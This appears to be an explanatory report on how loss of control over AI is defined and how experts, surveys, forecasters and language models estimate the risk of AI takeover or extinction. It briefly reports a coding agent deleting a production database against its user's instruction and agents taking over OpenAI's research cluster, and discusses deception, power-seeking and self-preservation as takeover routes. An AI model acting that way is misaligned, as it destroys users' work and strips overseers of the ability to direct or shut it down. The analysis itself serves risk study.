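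The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, defines the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition is broad enough to cover much smaller events. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that erased a company's production database after its user had told it not to change anything. They think the EU definition could include such cases, but the 2025 report's definition could not.

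The takeover of OpenAI's research cluster would probably count under the EU wording too, because OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents during the takeover. It would count under the 2026 report's wording only if regaining control had been extremely costly. According to Computer Weekly, the report concluded in February that AI systems could not yet cause loss of control. That conclusion could still hold after the events of July because the report's definition is so strict.

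The report's wording fits the takeover and new-species descriptions, since it describes machines that people can hardly get back under control. The EU's wording is closer to the careless-builder and normal-technology descriptions, because it describes a problem that a company can test for and fix in a single model. But the code's list of possible causes includes deception, power-seeking and self-replication, which come from the literature on takeover.

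Neither definition fits gradual disempowerment well. In an automated economy, every model might have an owner who could direct it and switch it off, while most people had no say in what the owners did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* comes closer, because its definition explicitly includes people passively ceding control. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because they consider it too uncertain. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, but only 12 described an outcome concretely enough for them to estimate its economic cost. Four of those 12 ended in extinction. Requiring a cost estimate makes sudden, obvious disasters more likely to be included.

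### Multiplying the steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith estimated the risk by 2070 from six premises. Each percentage assumes that the earlier premises are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable systems that make plans and understand their situation (65 per cent).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (80 per cent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
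4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40 per cent).
6. The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term prospects (95 per cent).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Anyone who now regards the first two premises as certain and keeps his original figures for the other four also gets about 10 per cent.

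*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) starts from four ways humanity might survive, all of which must fail for humanity to be destroyed. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems do appear, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

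If each of the four safeguards has a 50 per cent chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance of failing, the risk is about 66 per cent, and at 10 per cent it is 1 in 10,000. A ninefold disagreement about each safeguard therefore becomes a 6,561-fold disagreement about the overall risk. Cappelen and colleagues think the most optimistic figures are unreasonable. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that AI will never become extremely powerful must still be 75 per cent sure that, if it did, good goals or oversight would save people, to keep the risk down to 5 per cent.

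The phrase "given that the earlier ones have failed" matters because safeguards can fail for the same reason. If a ban fails because countries are racing each other, they may also neglect oversight. If the first safeguard has a 50 per cent chance of failing, and each of the others has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is about 26 per cent.

In practice, the estimated chance of disaster depends on how someone divides the problem into steps, though it shouldn't. Suppose a person would call almost any plausible step 80 per cent likely. If disaster requires six such steps, multiplying them gives a 26 per cent chance of disaster. If survival requires six such steps, such as finding a safe method and persuading every company to use it, the chance of survival is 26 per cent and the chance of disaster is 74 per cent. The multiplication is correct both times, so the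 conflict comes from the percentages, which the person hasn't adjusted to fit the way the question was divided.

A chain can also leave out whole routes to disaster or survival. Carlsmith's doesn't count disasters that don't involve power-seeking machines, so it could understate the total risk from AI. The four survival stories may leave out other ways to survive, such as several powerful machines keeping each other in check. A fifth safeguard with a 20 per cent chance of working would reduce the 6.25 per cent figure to 5 per cent.

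*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the problem differently. "P(doom)" is common shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. In the paper's model, a takeover by AI ends in disaster unless the AI is both well aligned and willing to accept correction. The risk is p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄, where p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ is the chance that it then takes over, and p₃ and p₄ are the chances of the two kinds of failure. Setting all four to 50 per cent gives a risk of about 19 per cent, three times the risk from giving each of four survival stories a 50 per cent chance.

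### Current estimates

The best-known numbers refer to different events, so their average would mean little. In November 2026 Christiano put the odds of a takeover at roughly 50 per cent if companies took the quickest and easiest route to building AI. He doesn't expect them to do that, so he hopes the true figure is much lower, but he still calls the risk "exceptionally high" under realistic policies. The 50 per cent is neither his forecast for the next three years nor an estimate of extinction.

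In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware. His estimate would exclude a takeover that left people alive, which Christiano's figure includes.

Hinton spoke in Toronto in November 2026 about how close superintelligence is, but the percentages usually attributed to him are older. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives his estimate as 10 to 20 per cent, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives 50 per cent for extinction after people lose control of a superintelligence. As this gap shows, such estimates are hard to interpret without the original question.

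Estimates also change as people repeat them. Russell told NDTV that the heads of the main AI companies put the chance of extinction at 10 to 50 per cent if they succeed in building superintelligence. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as giving a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could include a catastrophe that leaves most people alive.

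A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, still a standard source for the field as a whole, asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no time limit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered this question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The median reflects a typical researcher's answer, and the mean is higher because a minority are very worried. Answers of 0, 1, 5, 20 and 55 per cent, for example, would produce the same two figures.

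The 2026 paper reports that people at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, asked a similar question before the event began, gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent. They had chosen to attend, so their answers are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave much lower numbers. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, their median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, compared with 3 per cent among AI experts. Their record deserves some weight, but they earned it on questions that resolved within a few years. They have also since been wrong about AI, because they thought it very unlikely that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did.

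Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the 2023 survey's question. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent among the researchers surveyed. More expensive models gave higher estimates.

Kauk doesn't treat this agreement as independent evidence, because the models have probably learned from published surveys and from what people write about AI. The models also named loss of control over AI as the main cause in 88 per cent of answers, but they had to choose from four causes, and the closest option to gradual disempowerment was a category about competitive pressure.

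### Why the groups disagree

Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that its risks were overstated and that people could simply turn off a system that behaved badly. The other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers gave the claim about turning AI off an average of 1.3, and academics gave it 2.9.

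The least worried experts were also the least familiar with the safety literature. Of the whole sample, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts would improve the debate. That may be true, but the survey doesn't show that explanations would make people more worried, because people who already worry are more likely to read about the subject. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

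*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) suggests that explanation has limited effect on people's estimates. In the project, 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, read and debated for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The two groups were much closer when asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The worried group put that risk at about 40 per cent and the sceptics at about 30 per cent.

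Many of the sceptics did not think that people could control powerful machines forever. They expected slower change and more time for society to adapt. Even people who agree about everything else can give very different estimates if they consider different time frames, because a small yearly risk adds up. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, whereas Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years. They also count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of personal autonomy as destruction, but not a future in which machines rule and people still run their own lives, which Christiano would call a takeover.

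Both studies of disagreement predate the AI agents of 2026. In Field's survey, 42 per cent of experts agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. Anyone who relied on that belief now has good reason to raise their low estimate. A low estimate that depends on companies and governments responding in time is harder to judge, because the attack on Hugging Face showed a serious failure of monitoring and several ways to fix it.
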